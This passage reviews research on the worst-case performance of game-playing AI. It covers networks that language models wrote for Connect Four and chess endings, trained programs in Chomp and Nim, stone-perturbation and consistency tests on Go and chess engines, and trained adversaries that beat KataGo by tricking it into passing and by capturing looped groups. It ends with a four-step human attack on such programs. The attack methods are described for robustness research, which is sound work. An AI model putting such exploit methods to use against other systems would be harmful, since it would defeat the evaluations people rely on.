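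Only the Connect Four losses in which the network moved first, half of the total, can count towards exploitability, because the second player loses to perfect play anyway. The first player should win, so a single loss when moving first is enough to give the network an exploitability of 1, the maximum. The other 399 losses when moving first may add little, because the network always plays the same move in a given position, and if its opponent does too, they will repeat the same game.

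The searching opponent has an evaluation function as well as search, while the random opponent has no way of judging positions. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of search, although Garrido Merchán treats it as a controlled test on the grounds that only search separates the two opponents. Networks that other language models wrote for the same task did less badly, including a Connect Four network that won 26.55% of its games against a four-ply search.

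### Never losing and still not winning

A player with king and rook against a lone king can't lose, because a lone king can't give checkmate. The player can still fail to win, either by giving up the winning position (losing the rook or giving stalemate) or by keeping it and never delivering mate.

Garrido Merchán's rook network played checkmate in 84.9% of the 1,512 positions where mate in one was available. But it won 0.57% of 3,000 games against an opponent that chose the worst reply for the network at each turn. It lost the rook in 58.5% of those games, and in another 40.9% it kept a winning position but hadn't mated by the 40-move limit.

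The queen network, which won 9.13% of its games, failed only in the second way.

Garrido Merchán's explanation is that small failures compound. The rook network's moves brought mate closer in only 7% of positions, and a full win can take 16 such moves. Simply multiplying the success rates exaggerates the effect, though. The queen network's moves made progress in 39% of positions, which would give ten successes in a row about once in 12,000 tries, yet it won one game in eleven. Some positions are already close to mate, and a wasted move in these endings usually delays the win without preventing it.

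The opponent's skill mattered more in the rook ending than in the queen ending. Grok, another language model, wrote a network for each ending, and each network played 200 games against a randomly moving king and 200 against an optimal defender. The rook network mated the random king in 41.5% of games and the optimal defender in 1.0%. For the queen network, the figures were 19.5% and 10.0%.

A third pair, written by Claude Opus 5, shows how many weaknesses a single strong opponent can miss. Against one skilled defender, the rook network won 61.79% of games and the queen network 54.41%. A check of every defence found that the rook network could force mate from only 8.66% of positions and the queen network from 29.16%. We can't subtract these percentages from the win rates, because they count positions rather than games. But unless the games began from unusually easy positions, a defender who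 targeted these networks would have saved many more games.

### From hand-set weights to trained networks

Garrido Merchán's networks had no training data, so memorisation and gaps in a training set can't explain their failures. They can pass one-move tests and fail in full games because the rules that choose their moves don't form a plan. A trained network could have the same fault, but these results don't show how common it is, because the networks' rules came from the language model and training might produce quite different ones.

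A network can play these endgames well without searching if its weights store the distance to mate for every position. Claude Opus 5 wrote a version of its chess networks that does this, and they mated from all 175,168 rook positions and all 144,508 queen positions. Garrido Merchán therefore concludes that the limit lies in what a language model can work out as a compact set of rules, rather than in what a network of this type can represent.

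Liskowski and colleagues trained Othello networks that, without searching, won most of the points against opponents that looked one ply ahead, though they lost heavily to a five-ply search. The 800 straight losses therefore show only how one set of hand-written rules performed, and we need to test trained programs to learn what effect training has.

### Trained programs in Connect Four and Chomp

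Kong and colleagues trained two versions of each program, with three copies of each version. One version learned by self-play alone, as AlphaZero does. The other also received the oracle's best moves as training labels. Both used tree search.

In Connect Four, the self-play version matched the solver on 78.5% of moves in its own games. All 60 games had at least one miss, and the first miss usually came on the first or second move.

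The researchers print one game move by move, and it shows how much the solver's preference for fast wins affects the score. Eight of the 39 moves differed from the solver's choice, a match rate of 79.5%. Three of those eight only delayed a win or hastened a loss. The other five changed the result under perfect play, so the accuracy by game value was 34 out of 39, or 87.2%.

The same program played both sides, and neither side was trying to find the other's weaknesses. The first player opened away from the centre, which turned a winning position into a losing one. It later made one more value-losing move, and its opponent made three. The first player still won, as it would have with perfect play, so the result alone did not reveal the mistakes.

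Such mistakes also give the value network wrong labels, as could happen with AlphaGo's self-play data. The solver scored 814 positions as lost for the player to move, but that player went on to win in 117 of them.

The extra labels helped in Connect Four, but every game still contained a miss. The match rate rose to 84.9% in the program's own games, and the number of matches rose from 33 to 43 out of 56 on positions sampled from random play. The first miss came about four plies later on average.

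The labels helped much more in Chomp. Players take turns removing a square from a rectangular grid, along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the poisoned top-left square loses. The table shows the results on two boards. A game counts as perfect if neither side misses a winning move.

| Board and training | Right in its own games | Perfect games | Right on sampled positions |
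|---|---|---|---|
| 9×10, self-play only | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 17 of 34 |
| 9×10, with oracle labels | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 34 of 34 |
| 10×11, self-play only | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 14 of 35 |
| 10×11, with oracle labels | 100% | 60 of 60 | 29 of 35 |

With oracle labels, the program passed only one of the two tests on each board. On the 10×11 board, it played 60 perfect games but got six of 35 sampled positions wrong. On the 9×10 board, it got every sampled position right but made mistakes in 26 of its 60 games.

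The samples are small. With 29 right out of 35, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 92%. With 34 out of 34, we can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 8%.

The program won all 60 perfect games as first player, against a copy of itself in a lost position. Another opponent could choose different replies, so these wins don't show that the program is unbeatable. The six positions it missed aren't proof that it can be beaten, since some may arise only after a mistake that it never makes.

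In Chomp on a square board, the first player can win by knowing the right move in only a small fraction of positions. The player first takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner, which leaves one row and one column as two equal arms, and then copies each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. A 9×9 board has more than 48,000 positions, but this strategy requires the right move only at the start and in the 72 positions where the arms have different lengths. The self-play program followed the strategy without a mistake in the researchers' sample games on 9×9 and 10×10 boards.

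### Champions and experts in Nim

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) call a player a *champion* if it gets the best possible result against any opponent from the usual starting position, and an *expert* if it plays correctly in every position. A player that knew only the copying strategy in square Chomp could be a champion when moving first without being an expert.

They tested the difference in Nim, where players take any number of counters from one heap and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player can tell who is winning by writing the heap sizes in binary and counting the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move will lose against correct play. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the eights column has one 1 and the units column has five, so the player to move can win by taking the whole heap of nine, which makes every count even.

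A rule that depends on whether a count is odd or even is hard for a neural network to learn. Changing a single digit switches the count between odd and even, so seeing most of the board may give no clue to the answer. In chess or Go, part of the board usually gives some indication of who is ahead.

Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on boards with five, six and seven heaps. Its value network correctly classified 90% of positions with five heaps, a little over 60% with six, and close to 50% with seven, which they describe as random guessing. The policy network was also hardly better than random with seven heaps.

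The value scores are worse than they look, because most Nim positions are wins for the player to move. Of the 3,840 positions with five heaps, only 384 are losses. A program that always predicted a win would be right 90% of the time, the same as the trained network. With seven heaps, always predicting a win would be right 93.6% of the time if every position counted equally. The policy scores are better evidence of what the network learned.

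To find out whether self-play or the network caused the problem, Zhou and Riis replaced the five-heap network with lookup tables and kept the same training method. The tables were correct in about 80% of positions, roughly twice the policy network's score. They also trained the original network on a version of Nim in which each player has separate heaps, so odd and even counts don't matter. It learned the best strategy within ten rounds of training. Both results suggest the network's difficulty with the counting rule is a large part of the problem.

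The program's Elo rating rose throughout training with five heaps, rose more slowly with six and levelled off with seven. Zhou and Riis use the rating to measure whether the program is a champion, but all its opponents were earlier versions of itself, so the rating doesn't test whether it meets their definition of one.

The policy network made a severe error in a Nim position with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9. The only winning move is to take seven from the heap of nine, but the network gave a 97.4% probability to taking eight. After more than four million simulations, the search had tried the winning move only about nine times.

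An opponent who moves first can reach this position immediately by taking two from the heap of seven. But that move gives up a forced win, so the program's error only gives the win back. When the program moves first, it takes the heap of nine, and the position can never arise. The error therefore counts against the program in an accuracy test but adds nothing to its exploitability.

An error in the seven-heap opening would matter far more, because the program should win when it moves first. Zhou and Riis report that more than four million simulations failed to identify any of three winning moves. But one move on their list, taking seven from the heap of nine, loses by the counting rule. The third winning move is to take three from that heap. Their figures therefore show that the search missed two of the three winning moves. If it also missed the third, the program would give up a winning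 position on its first turn, and its exploitability would be 1.

### The studies side by side

The table brings together the main results that include both a score for individual positions and some form of full play.

| Study and program | Score on positions | Opponent | Result in full play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garrido Merchán, small Connect Four, hand-set | 100% of 104,399 | Every legal reply | Game value from every position |
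| Garrido Merchán, rook ending, hand-set | 84.9% of mates in one | Worst reply at each turn | Won 0.57% |
| Garrido Merchán, queen ending, hand-set | 100% of mates in one | Worst reply at each turn | Won 9.13% |
| Kong and colleagues, Connect Four, self-play | 33 of 56 | Itself | 0 of 60 games free of misses |
| Kong and colleagues, 10×11 Chomp, oracle labels | 29 of 35 | Itself | 60 of 60 games free of misses |
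| Zhou and Riis, seven-heap Nim, self-play | About 50% of value judgements | Its earlier versions | Rating levelled off |

None of the trained programs in the table was tested against a best response, although some of the games are small enough to compute one. Five-heap Nim has 3,840 positions and 10×11 Chomp has 352,716. With the program's settings and random seed fixed, an exhaustive search would need at most one reply from the program for each position. At one second per reply, that would take about an hour for Nim and four days for Chomp. The search would show whether the program with 60 perfect games can be beaten when it moves first.

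## Errors found by altering positions

In chess and Go, which are too large to search exhaustively, researchers can look for errors without playing out a game. They take an ordinary position, change it in a way that shouldn't affect the right answer, and see whether the program's answer changes. This can expose errors that random testing would almost never find, but it doesn't show whether an opponent could bring about the altered position.

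### Pointless stones in Go

A change too small for people to notice can make a neural network mislabel a picture. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) adapted this idea to Go. Every change to a Go board is visible, so they looked for changes that don't matter. They took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones in areas that one player already controlled, where an extra stone gains nothing. When they added one stone, they had the other side pass, so the same player was still to move. When they added two, they used one of each colour.

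Go has no oracle that gives the true value of a position, so KataGo served as the *examiner* that confirmed whether a stone was meaningless. KataGo was the strongest of the four open-source programs tested, and it used 800 visits per position. A stone counted as meaningless if it changed KataGo's estimate of the winning chances by at most 0.1.

Let $s$ be the original position and $s'$ the altered one, and let $a$ and $a'$ be the moves the tested program chooses in them. Write $V$ for the examiner's estimate of a position and $Q$ for its estimate after a given move. The altered position counted as an error if

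$$|V(s)-Q(s,a)| \le 0.15 \quad\text{and}\quad |V(s')-Q(s',a')| \ge \eta,$$

with $\eta$ set to 0.5 or 0.7. In other words, the program plays well on the original board, and on the altered board it throws away at least 50 or 70 percentage points of winning chances. The researchers also required that $a$ was still a good move on the altered board and that $a'$ was already a bad one on the original. A similar test looked for wrong estimates of who was winning.

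The examiner also uses a neural network, so the same stones might cause errors in its estimates. To reduce this risk, the researchers also had it evaluate the original board's best move on the altered board, and kept the higher of the two estimates.

The final check used a *verifier* much weaker than the program, because a mistake that a weak player can see can be confirmed without trusting the examiner. Three amateurs looked at 100 examples and quickly agreed that the added stones were pointless in 90% of them. They accepted the rest after longer thought and discussion. With the original move as a hint, they recognised every bad move that a network had chosen without search, but only 70% of those the program had chosen with tree search. The examiner's judgement is the only evidence that the other 30% were mistakes.

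### Finding the stones

A game had about 600,000 altered positions on average, too many for the slow examiner to check, so Lan and colleagues used two shortcuts. They worked backwards from the end of the game, because a point where a stone matters late in the game probably mattered earlier too. Once they had ruled out a point, they skipped it in all earlier positions.

The other shortcut follows from the definitions. Let $v$ be the tested program's own estimate. In a value error, $v(s')$ differs from $V(s')$ by at least $\eta$, while $V(s')$ differs from $V(s)$ by at most 0.1. Therefore

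$$|v(s')-V(s)| \ge \eta - 0.1.$$

The examiner has already computed $V(s)$, so only the fast network needs to evaluate each altered board. This test eliminated more than 99% of candidates, and the whole search was usually over 100 times faster than checking every candidate.

The table shows results for four networks playing without search, strongest program first, with $\eta = 0.5$. A game counts as a success if at least one altered position in it produced an error.

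| Network | Games with a wrong estimate | Network evaluations per game | Games with a bad move | Network evaluations per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 100% | 6,152 | 92% | 128,228 |
| Leela Zero | 98% | 37,533 | 97% | 17,218 |
| ELF OpenGo | 100% | 11,108 | 97% | 16,387 |
| CGI | 100% | 40 | 96% | 16,495 |

These percentages can be high even when errors are very rare. The search found a bad move by KataGo about once per 139,000 evaluations, so a random sample of a few thousand altered positions would probably contain none.

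Stronger play went with more robust moves but not with more robust estimates. KataGo, which beat Leela Zero in over 99% of games when both used 800 visits, was by far the hardest to trick into a bad move, but its estimates were easier to corrupt than those of Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo. Even the link between strength and robust moves is uncertain. KataGo with search judged the moves, and it would be most likely to miss errors that it shared with KataGo's network. The other three programs also differed little in how easily they were tricked into bad moves.

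The attack worked least often on games that AlphaGo Master played against human champions, perhaps because one-sided games contain few positions where a single move could change the winner. To test this explanation, the researchers had KataGo play 20 games against a smaller version of itself limited to five visits. Adding one stone did not produce a bad move in any of them.

### What tree search corrects

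Lan and colleagues repeated the attack on KataGo with small search budgets, using 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself. A budget of one visit is the same as using the network alone.

| Visits | Bad move after one added stone | Bad move after one or two | Wrong estimate after one or two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% | 95% |
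| 25 | 79% | 100% | 89% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% | 58% |

The paper's abstract gives 58% for bad moves at 50 visits, but its detailed results give that figure for wrong estimates. Searching for only a few visits didn't help, probably because a short search barely tries a move that the network rates as unlikely, as in Plaskett's puzzle. Fifty visits helped considerably, and the trend suggests that larger budgets would help more, but the table doesn't go beyond 50, far fewer than the examiner's 800.

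Some of the errors came from the order of the moves rather than the arrangement of the stones. KataGo's network takes the most recent moves as input, and the added stones displaced the opponent's last real move. When the researchers averaged the network's outputs for the same board under two different move orders, the success rate for inducing bad moves fell from 84% to 58% with one added stone, and from 100% to 89% with up to two.

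The method also worked in NoGo, a Go variant without human experts, where the verifier was an older kind of tree-search program. The tested network had won all 1,000 games against this verifier. Yet half of the network's 20 self-play games yielded an altered position where the network made a serious mistake that the verifier could confirm.

### Contradictions in chess

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, did without an examiner. They compared a chess program's evaluations of pairs of positions whose true values are linked by the rules of the game:

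- **Mirrored positions:** if White and Black exchange set-ups and the turn passes to the other side, the player to move has the same prospects as before.
- **Board transformations:** if there are no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing.
- **Forced moves:** if a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change the result.
- **Recommended moves:** if the program plays the move it considers best, its evaluation should stay about the same.

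Software engineers call this *metamorphic testing*. It checks whether a program's answers to related questions fit together when nobody knows the correct answers.

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero with a search of 400 nodes per position. Leela's evaluations run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. They generated 200,000 random positions with four pieces on each side to test board transformations, and took 400,000 middlegame positions from master games to test the other rules. The table shows how often two evaluations that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

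| Rule | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| Mirrored positions | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% | 0% |

A contradiction proves an error even though nobody knows the true value. Call that value $v$, and let $x$ and $y$ be the two evaluations, both from the same player's side. Then

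$$|x-y| \le |x-v| + |y-v|,$$

so at least one evaluation is wrong by at least half the difference between them. We can't tell which, because $v$ could lie near either one, and both may be wrong. If they differ by more than 1, at least one is more than 0.5 from the truth and so lies closer to a wrong result than to the right one. Fewer than 0.01% of Leela's pairs were that far apart. A difference of 0.05 proves very little, since two evaluations of a drawn position could each be off by 0.025.

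Passing these tests is weak evidence of good play. For example, the eight-counter program that errs at five could evaluate each pile by the result it gets when it plays both sides. Its evaluations before and after its own move would then always agree, so it would always pass the recommended-move test, but it would still lose every game in which it moves first against a best response.

### More search and better search for errors

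Leela's contradictions became rarer as its search grew, but slowly. For recommended moves, the share of evaluations that differed by more than 0.1 was 32.9% with a single node, 2.6% with 400 and 0.5% with 3,200. Going from 400 to 3,200 nodes reduced contradictions by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold, which is an average of roughly 30% to 47% per doubling of the search.

Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm to look for contradictions, with Leela searching 1,600 nodes. The algorithm kept the pawnless positions with the largest contradictions and recombined or slightly changed them to produce new positions. After 50,000 positions, differences above 0.5 made up 0.2% to 0.5% of the total across three runs, compared with 0.05% for random positions. The algorithm found fewer of the smallest differences because it was designed to look for large ones.

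Stockfish produced contradictions too. Fluri and colleagues compared its neural evaluation with its older hand-written one, giving each enough search to match Leela's strength. The hand-written version needed about 50 times as many nodes and was usually more consistent. It lost that advantage when both versions searched the same number of nodes, which suggests that the extra search had made it more consistent.

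Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, question how much such contradictions matter. They repeated an earlier test that ran Stockfish at a depth of only ten plies on positions that included random ones and chess problems. They confirmed its results but found far fewer contradictions with deeper searches and positions from real games. They also report that the differences for any given position disappear beyond some search depth.

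The contradictions arose mainly because Stockfish can try moves in a different order in a position and its transformed copy, which can affect what a limited search finds. Martin and colleagues therefore regard them as a feature of the search, not a bug.

That conclusion is reasonable for people maintaining Stockfish's code, but worst-case play concerns the program at the search budget it actually uses. Martin and colleagues give an example position from a Magnus Carlsen game. At a depth of 20 plies, Stockfish put White ahead by 0.66 pawns. With the colours exchanged, it should have put Black ahead by 0.66, but it gave Black a lead of 2.17. At least one of those evaluations is wrong, whatever a deeper search would find.

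### Language models judging chess positions

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied similar tests to six language models. They asked each model to evaluate positions in *centipawns* (hundredths of a pawn) and measured accuracy as the average difference from Stockfish's evaluation. They measured stability with 500 pairs for each type of change. These included exchanging colours, mirroring the board from left to right, rotating a pawnless board by 180 degrees, and describing the position in words instead of standard chess notation. They also paired positions one move apart and compared the change in the model's evaluation with the change in Stockfish's.

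In the table, lower errors are better. The last column shows how many rotated pairs received evaluations that differed by at most 300 centipawns, about the value of a knight or bishop.

| Model | Accuracy error | Stability error, without rotation | Consistent rotated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 330 | 194 | 3.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 362 | 186 | 2.8% |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 394 | 207 | 9.0% |
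| DeepSeek Chat | 443 | 253 | 1.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 595 | 586 | 3.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 736 | 637 | 10.6% |

The rankings by accuracy and by stability differ only in the first two places, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 first for accuracy and GPT-5.1 first for stability. This difference may be due to chance, because their stability errors were only eight centipawns apart and each model evaluated each input once. The rankings agree partly because the stability test, like the accuracy test, uses Stockfish as a reference for pairs of positions one move apart.

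Rotation was much harder, and all six models failed on rotated boards. The paper's original abstract describes an "Accuracy-Stability Paradox", citing GPT-5.1's good accuracy and its average rotation error of more than 2,500 centipawns, the highest of the six. The revised analysis shows that this comparison was misleading because the averages left out pairs where a model declined to answer or claimed a forced mate. GPT-5.1 gave ordinary scores to both boards in 366 pairs, so its average included most of its failures, while DeepSeek Chat did so in only 32 pairs and most of its failures were left out.

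Many of these failures came from misreading the board. The models declined to evaluate 1,367 rotated positions, and 818 of those answers included the false claim that one side had more than one king. The models declined only 355 times on the same positions before rotation. Song and colleagues suggest that the models are used to notation that lists Black's home rows first, and that rotation puts White's pieces in those rows instead.

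Contradictions were common even without rotation. When a model gave ordinary scores to both versions of a position, the two scores differed by more than 300 centipawns in 13.0% to 40.9% of pairs, depending on the model. The models differ greatly from Leela in this respect, so their results show little about dedicated chess programs.

### From a wrong answer to a lost game

The Go attack produces positions that are especially hard to reach in play. It starts from a position where it is the program's turn and adds either one stone and a pass or one stone of each colour, so it is the program's turn again. To reach the altered position directly, the program would have to pass or play a pointless stone, but the test uses only original positions where the program plays a good move. Unless that good move is a pass, a program that always plays the same move in a given position never goes directly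 from the original position to the altered one.

An opponent might try to reach the same board through a different order of moves, such as by playing the pointless stone earlier. The program would then usually respond with different moves, which would change the rest of the board. Even if the stones ended up in the same places, the different move history might prevent the error.

Leela's contradictions on master-game positions are closer to real play than those on random pawnless positions. In one master-game position, Leela recommended a rook move for Black and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After the move, it gave Black no chance, because White could force mate. An opponent could exploit this mistake immediately if the position arose, but human players had chosen the moves for both sides that led to it, and Leela might have avoided it. The random pawnless positions are even weaker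 evidence of what an opponent could force.

A wrong evaluation also doesn't always lead to a wrong move. Leela could mistake a drawn position for a win and still play the move that draws. The error may cause harm earlier in the game, because a program that overrates a position will tend to steer towards it, which helps the opponent.

We could test whether an altered position matters by having a strong engine play the frozen program from there, using only positions the program shouldn't lose. If the engine won, we would look for a way to force that position, or a similar one, from the start of a game. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't systematically steer programs into the positions they found. They suggest training an opponent against one particular program and building some of that program's known errors into the training.

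## Trained opponents in games too large to search

An altered position matters only if an opponent can bring it about. Researchers can test this directly by having an opponent play full legal games from the start. Chess and Go have too many possible games to search exhaustively, so researchers train a second program to beat the one being tested. The second program learns from its wins and losses, much as AlphaZero does, but always plays against the same frozen program.

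### Turning a game into a one-player problem

Once we freeze a program, its replies may still be random, but their probabilities never change, like those of dice rolls in backgammon. This leaves the opponent with a one-player problem, which reinforcement learning can tackle without visiting every position. Timbers and colleagues point out that the optimal policy for this problem is exactly a best response to the frozen program.

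Training on a game as large as Go will stop short of the optimum. Whatever opponent $\hat\sigma$ comes out of it can't do better than a best response, so its results give a lower bound on the program's shortfall in each seat:

$$\delta_i(\pi)\;\ge\; v_i^* - u_i(\pi,\hat\sigma).$$

Nobody knows the game value $v_i^*$ for full-size Go, but we don't need it if the trained opponent plays both colours equally often. The values for the two seats add up to zero and cancel when we average. If the opponent wins a share $w$ of its games and there are no draws, then

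$$\text{exploitability}(\pi)\;\ge\; 2w-1.$$

If a trained opponent wins 97% of its games against a program, the program's exploitability is at least 0.94, where the maximum is 1. The bound falls to zero at a 50% win rate and is uninformative below that, because exploitability can't be negative. A failed attack therefore proves very little. The program may be sound, or the opponent's training may have been too short or badly set up.

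### Checking the method where exact answers exist

The method that Timbers and colleagues developed is called ISMCTS-BR, for "information set Monte Carlo tree search best response". Before each move it runs many simulations, and each simulation has three steps:

1. Draw the fixed player's hidden cards at random, using the exact probability of each hand given the fixed player's actions so far. (Chess and Go have nothing hidden, so the method skips this step.)
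2. Move down the search tree. On the opponent's turns, choose moves as AlphaZero's search does. On the fixed player's turns, look up the fixed player's own policy and follow it.
3. On reaching a new position, record the network's estimate of the result, or the actual result if the game is over.

The opponent then chooses its move based on how many times the search tried each one. Its network learns to predict those counts and the final results. Local best response, the poker method described earlier, also calculates the probabilities of the hidden cards, but it looks one action ahead and uses a hand-made formula for what comes after.

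Timbers and colleagues first tested ISMCTS-BR on fixed players, and they knew the exact worst case for most of these players. The table shows how much of a best response's winnings ISMCTS-BR achieved. The "rough equilibrium" players came from only ten rounds of CFR+, an algorithm that gets closer to equilibrium play with each round, so they were still exploitable.

| Game | Fixed player | Share of the best response's winnings |
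|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | Random | 98% |
| Goofspiel, a bidding game, with 4 to 6 cards | Random | 95% to 97% |
| Goofspiel with 4 to 6 cards | Rough equilibrium | 95.7% to 99.9% |
| Scotland Yard, a pursuit game, on small maps | Random | 96% to 99% |
| Scotland Yard on small maps | Rough equilibrium | 94.9% to 99.9% |
| Limit hold'em | Random | 90% |
| Limit hold'em | Always raises | 89% |
| No-limit hold'em with four actions | Always raises | 77% |

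The 77% is probably too low, because no exact figure was available and the researchers divided by an upper limit instead.

The method also shows how hard a player's flaws are to find, measured by how much training an opponent needs to exploit them. In Leduc poker, a player who always folds has an exploitability of 1, and a CFR+ player stopped after seven iterations has an exploitability of 1.01, but ISMCTS-BR needed more training to exploit the CFR+ player.

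How well these checks carry over to large games is uncertain, and a test on the poker program Slumbot is a reason for caution. ISMCTS-BR won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind per hand from a reproduction of Slumbot. Local best response, a one-step search, won less than that from the original when it could bet in every round, but won 4,020 when it could only check or call in the first two rounds. If the reproduction was faithful, ISMCTS-BR, a general method using far more computing power, found less than a third of the loss that local best response had already exposed.

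### AlphaZero's Go programs

Timbers and colleagues then trained opponents against two Go programs of the AlphaZero type. One program's value network learned from final results, as in the original design, and the other's learned from the program's own estimates 25 steps later. Both programs ran 800 simulations per move. To save computation, the trained opponents predicted the programs' replies by taking moves from the policy network without search.

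The program that learned from its own estimates won about 77% of its games against the original design. Yet the trained opponent beat it in roughly 40% of games and beat the original design in 20%. Timbers and colleagues take this as a warning to developers who choose between versions by playing them against each other.

The warning is sensible, but this evidence for it is weak. Both figures are below 50%, where the bound is useless. Even informative bounds wouldn't show which program was more exploitable, because either program's true worst case could be much worse than its bound.

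The researchers got better results by training the opponent on a *curriculum*, a schedule of increasing difficulty. The opponent first played AlphaZero limited to one simulation per move, and the researchers then raised the limit in stages to 800, keeping what the opponent had learned. According to the paper, this brought the opponent's results to around 90%. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, read the paper's graph as 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% against 800 simulations. On either reading, the low win rates from the earlier runs were mostly due to how the opponents had trained.

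### The attack on KataGo

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They could run its network on any position but could not see its weights. Their opponent, which they call an *adversary*, had a network with 6 blocks of layers, compared with KataGo's 40. They started training it from random weights, partly to steer it toward exploiting KataGo's weaknesses instead of becoming another strong Go player.

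Wang and colleagues trained the adversary only on its own moves, since the aim was to beat KataGo, not copy it. During its search, the adversary used KataGo's policy network to predict KataGo's replies. This models KataGo accurately when it plays without search, but underestimates its strength when it plays with search. They also built a version that ran KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's turns in the tree. This models KataGo properly, but multiplies the computation by KataGo's search budget.

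A randomly initialized network loses almost every game to KataGo, which gives it little to learn from, so the researchers also used a curriculum. KataGo's developers publish old versions of the network, so the adversary could start against a weak one and move to a later one each time its win rate passed 50%. The adversary could also learn from games it lost, because KataGo's training method trains the network to predict other things besides the winner, such as which player will own each point on the board at the end of the game.

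The first successful adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass before capturing its stones. A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row, and under the rules used here, an empty area counts for a player only if no enemy stone borders it. The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones across the rest of the board, where KataGo was far ahead and could have captured them. KataGo passed instead, and the adversary then passed to end the game. Most of KataGo's territory didn't count because the scattered stones bordered it.

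In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, it always estimated its winning chances at above 99.5%, and on average it predicted a win by about 135 points when it was one move away from losing by 86. The adversary's smaller network evaluated the same positions almost exactly, so a neural network can learn to evaluate them.

Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo's code so that it could pass only when its remaining moves were all inside territory it could not lose. The adversary lost all 1,600 test games against the patched program. But a new adversary, trained by the same method, won all 1,048 games against the patched program playing without search. It is called the *cyclic adversary* because it wins by capturing a group of stones that forms a loop.

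| Adversary | Training, in days on one V100 GPU | Share of KataGo's training | Wins against KataGo without search | Wins against KataGo at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing | 20.4 | 0.13% | 99.9% | Attack fails from 32 visits up |
| Cyclic | 2,223 | Just under 14% | 100% | 97.3% |

The results in the table are against KataGo without the patch. After the cyclic adversary's curriculum reached the newest network, it continued by doubling KataGo's search budget in stages to 131,072 visits. These late stages used most of the compute because KataGo had to search in every game. The adversary played less than 2% as many training games as KataGo did. An earlier version of the adversary, with about half the training, won 94% of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits.

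### How the adversary wins

An expert player on the team analysed a typical game. The adversary opens badly, and before move 10 KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at above 90%. Around move 20, the adversary builds a small group in one quarter of the board that looks dead. It then plays mostly near the edges and leaves the centre to KataGo.

From move 74, the trained opponent slowly encircles the KataGo stones that surround its small group. Those stones form a closed loop, which KataGo could save for more than 100 moves. The expert thought someone who had played for a few months might find the saving move, but KataGo plays elsewhere until move 189, after which it can't save the loop or the game.

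About 40% of the way through training, the adversary was beating KataGo without search by capturing large, nearly surrounded groups, most of which were not loops. Soon afterwards, it was capturing mostly loops. It began to win consistently against KataGo with search only near the end, when it had learned to set traps that took more moves to close.

As the adversary improved against the newest network, it got worse against a much weaker one from early in KataGo's training, so the weaker network was safer against this adversary. The expert doubted that the weak network judged the dangerous positions any better. It made more unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, as human beginners do, and some of these happened to save the group.

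### What the network misjudges about loops

In Go, a group's *liberties* are the empty points next to it, and the opponent captures the group by filling them all. David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that its network counts the liberties of a group that forms a loop more than once. The network passes information from each point to its neighbours, layer by layer. He suggests that information about a liberty travels round the loop and back to where it started, and that the network cannot distinguish it from information about a new liberty. The network would then greatly overestimate the group's liberties.

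Wang and colleagues used the *cross-entropy loss* to measure how badly KataGo misjudged these games. This loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability a program gave to the result that occurred. A program that gives itself a 99% chance of winning has a loss of 0.01 if it wins and 4.6 if it is defeated. In the games KataGo lost to the adversary, its cross-entropy loss was well above the level for self-play through most of the game and did not come down until 40 to 50 moves from the end. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning often stayed above 99% until one move before the capture. In one game, the estimate swung wildly over about 25 moves before settling on defeat.

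The researchers also looked for the source of the error inside the network. They took a position with a loop and changed one or two stones to break the loop without changing anything else important. They then compared the network's *activations*, the numbers each layer passes to the next, for the two positions. The activations were similar up to layer 25, but in layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the whole board. The same channels stood out in three such pairs of positions, but not in a control pair where the loop was already broken and the change didn't affect it.

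KataGo's developers later trained it on looped positions, and this changed the same channels. That is fairly good evidence that the channels respond to loops, but not that they cause the mistake, because the researchers didn't alter the channels to see whether KataGo's judgement improved. The retrained networks also began to differ from the old one several layers earlier, and Wang and colleagues say the problem may start there. These findings are consistent with Wu's explanation but don't test it directly.

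### Other programs and human players

Without further training, the cyclic adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other strong Go programs. These rates are low, but the adversary was at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's replies, and its opponents kept making different moves.

A person can adjust to that. The Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer, in four stages:

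1. Build a small group for the program to surround.
2. Surround the stones that surround it.
3. Make sure of the capture before the program defends.
4. Hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

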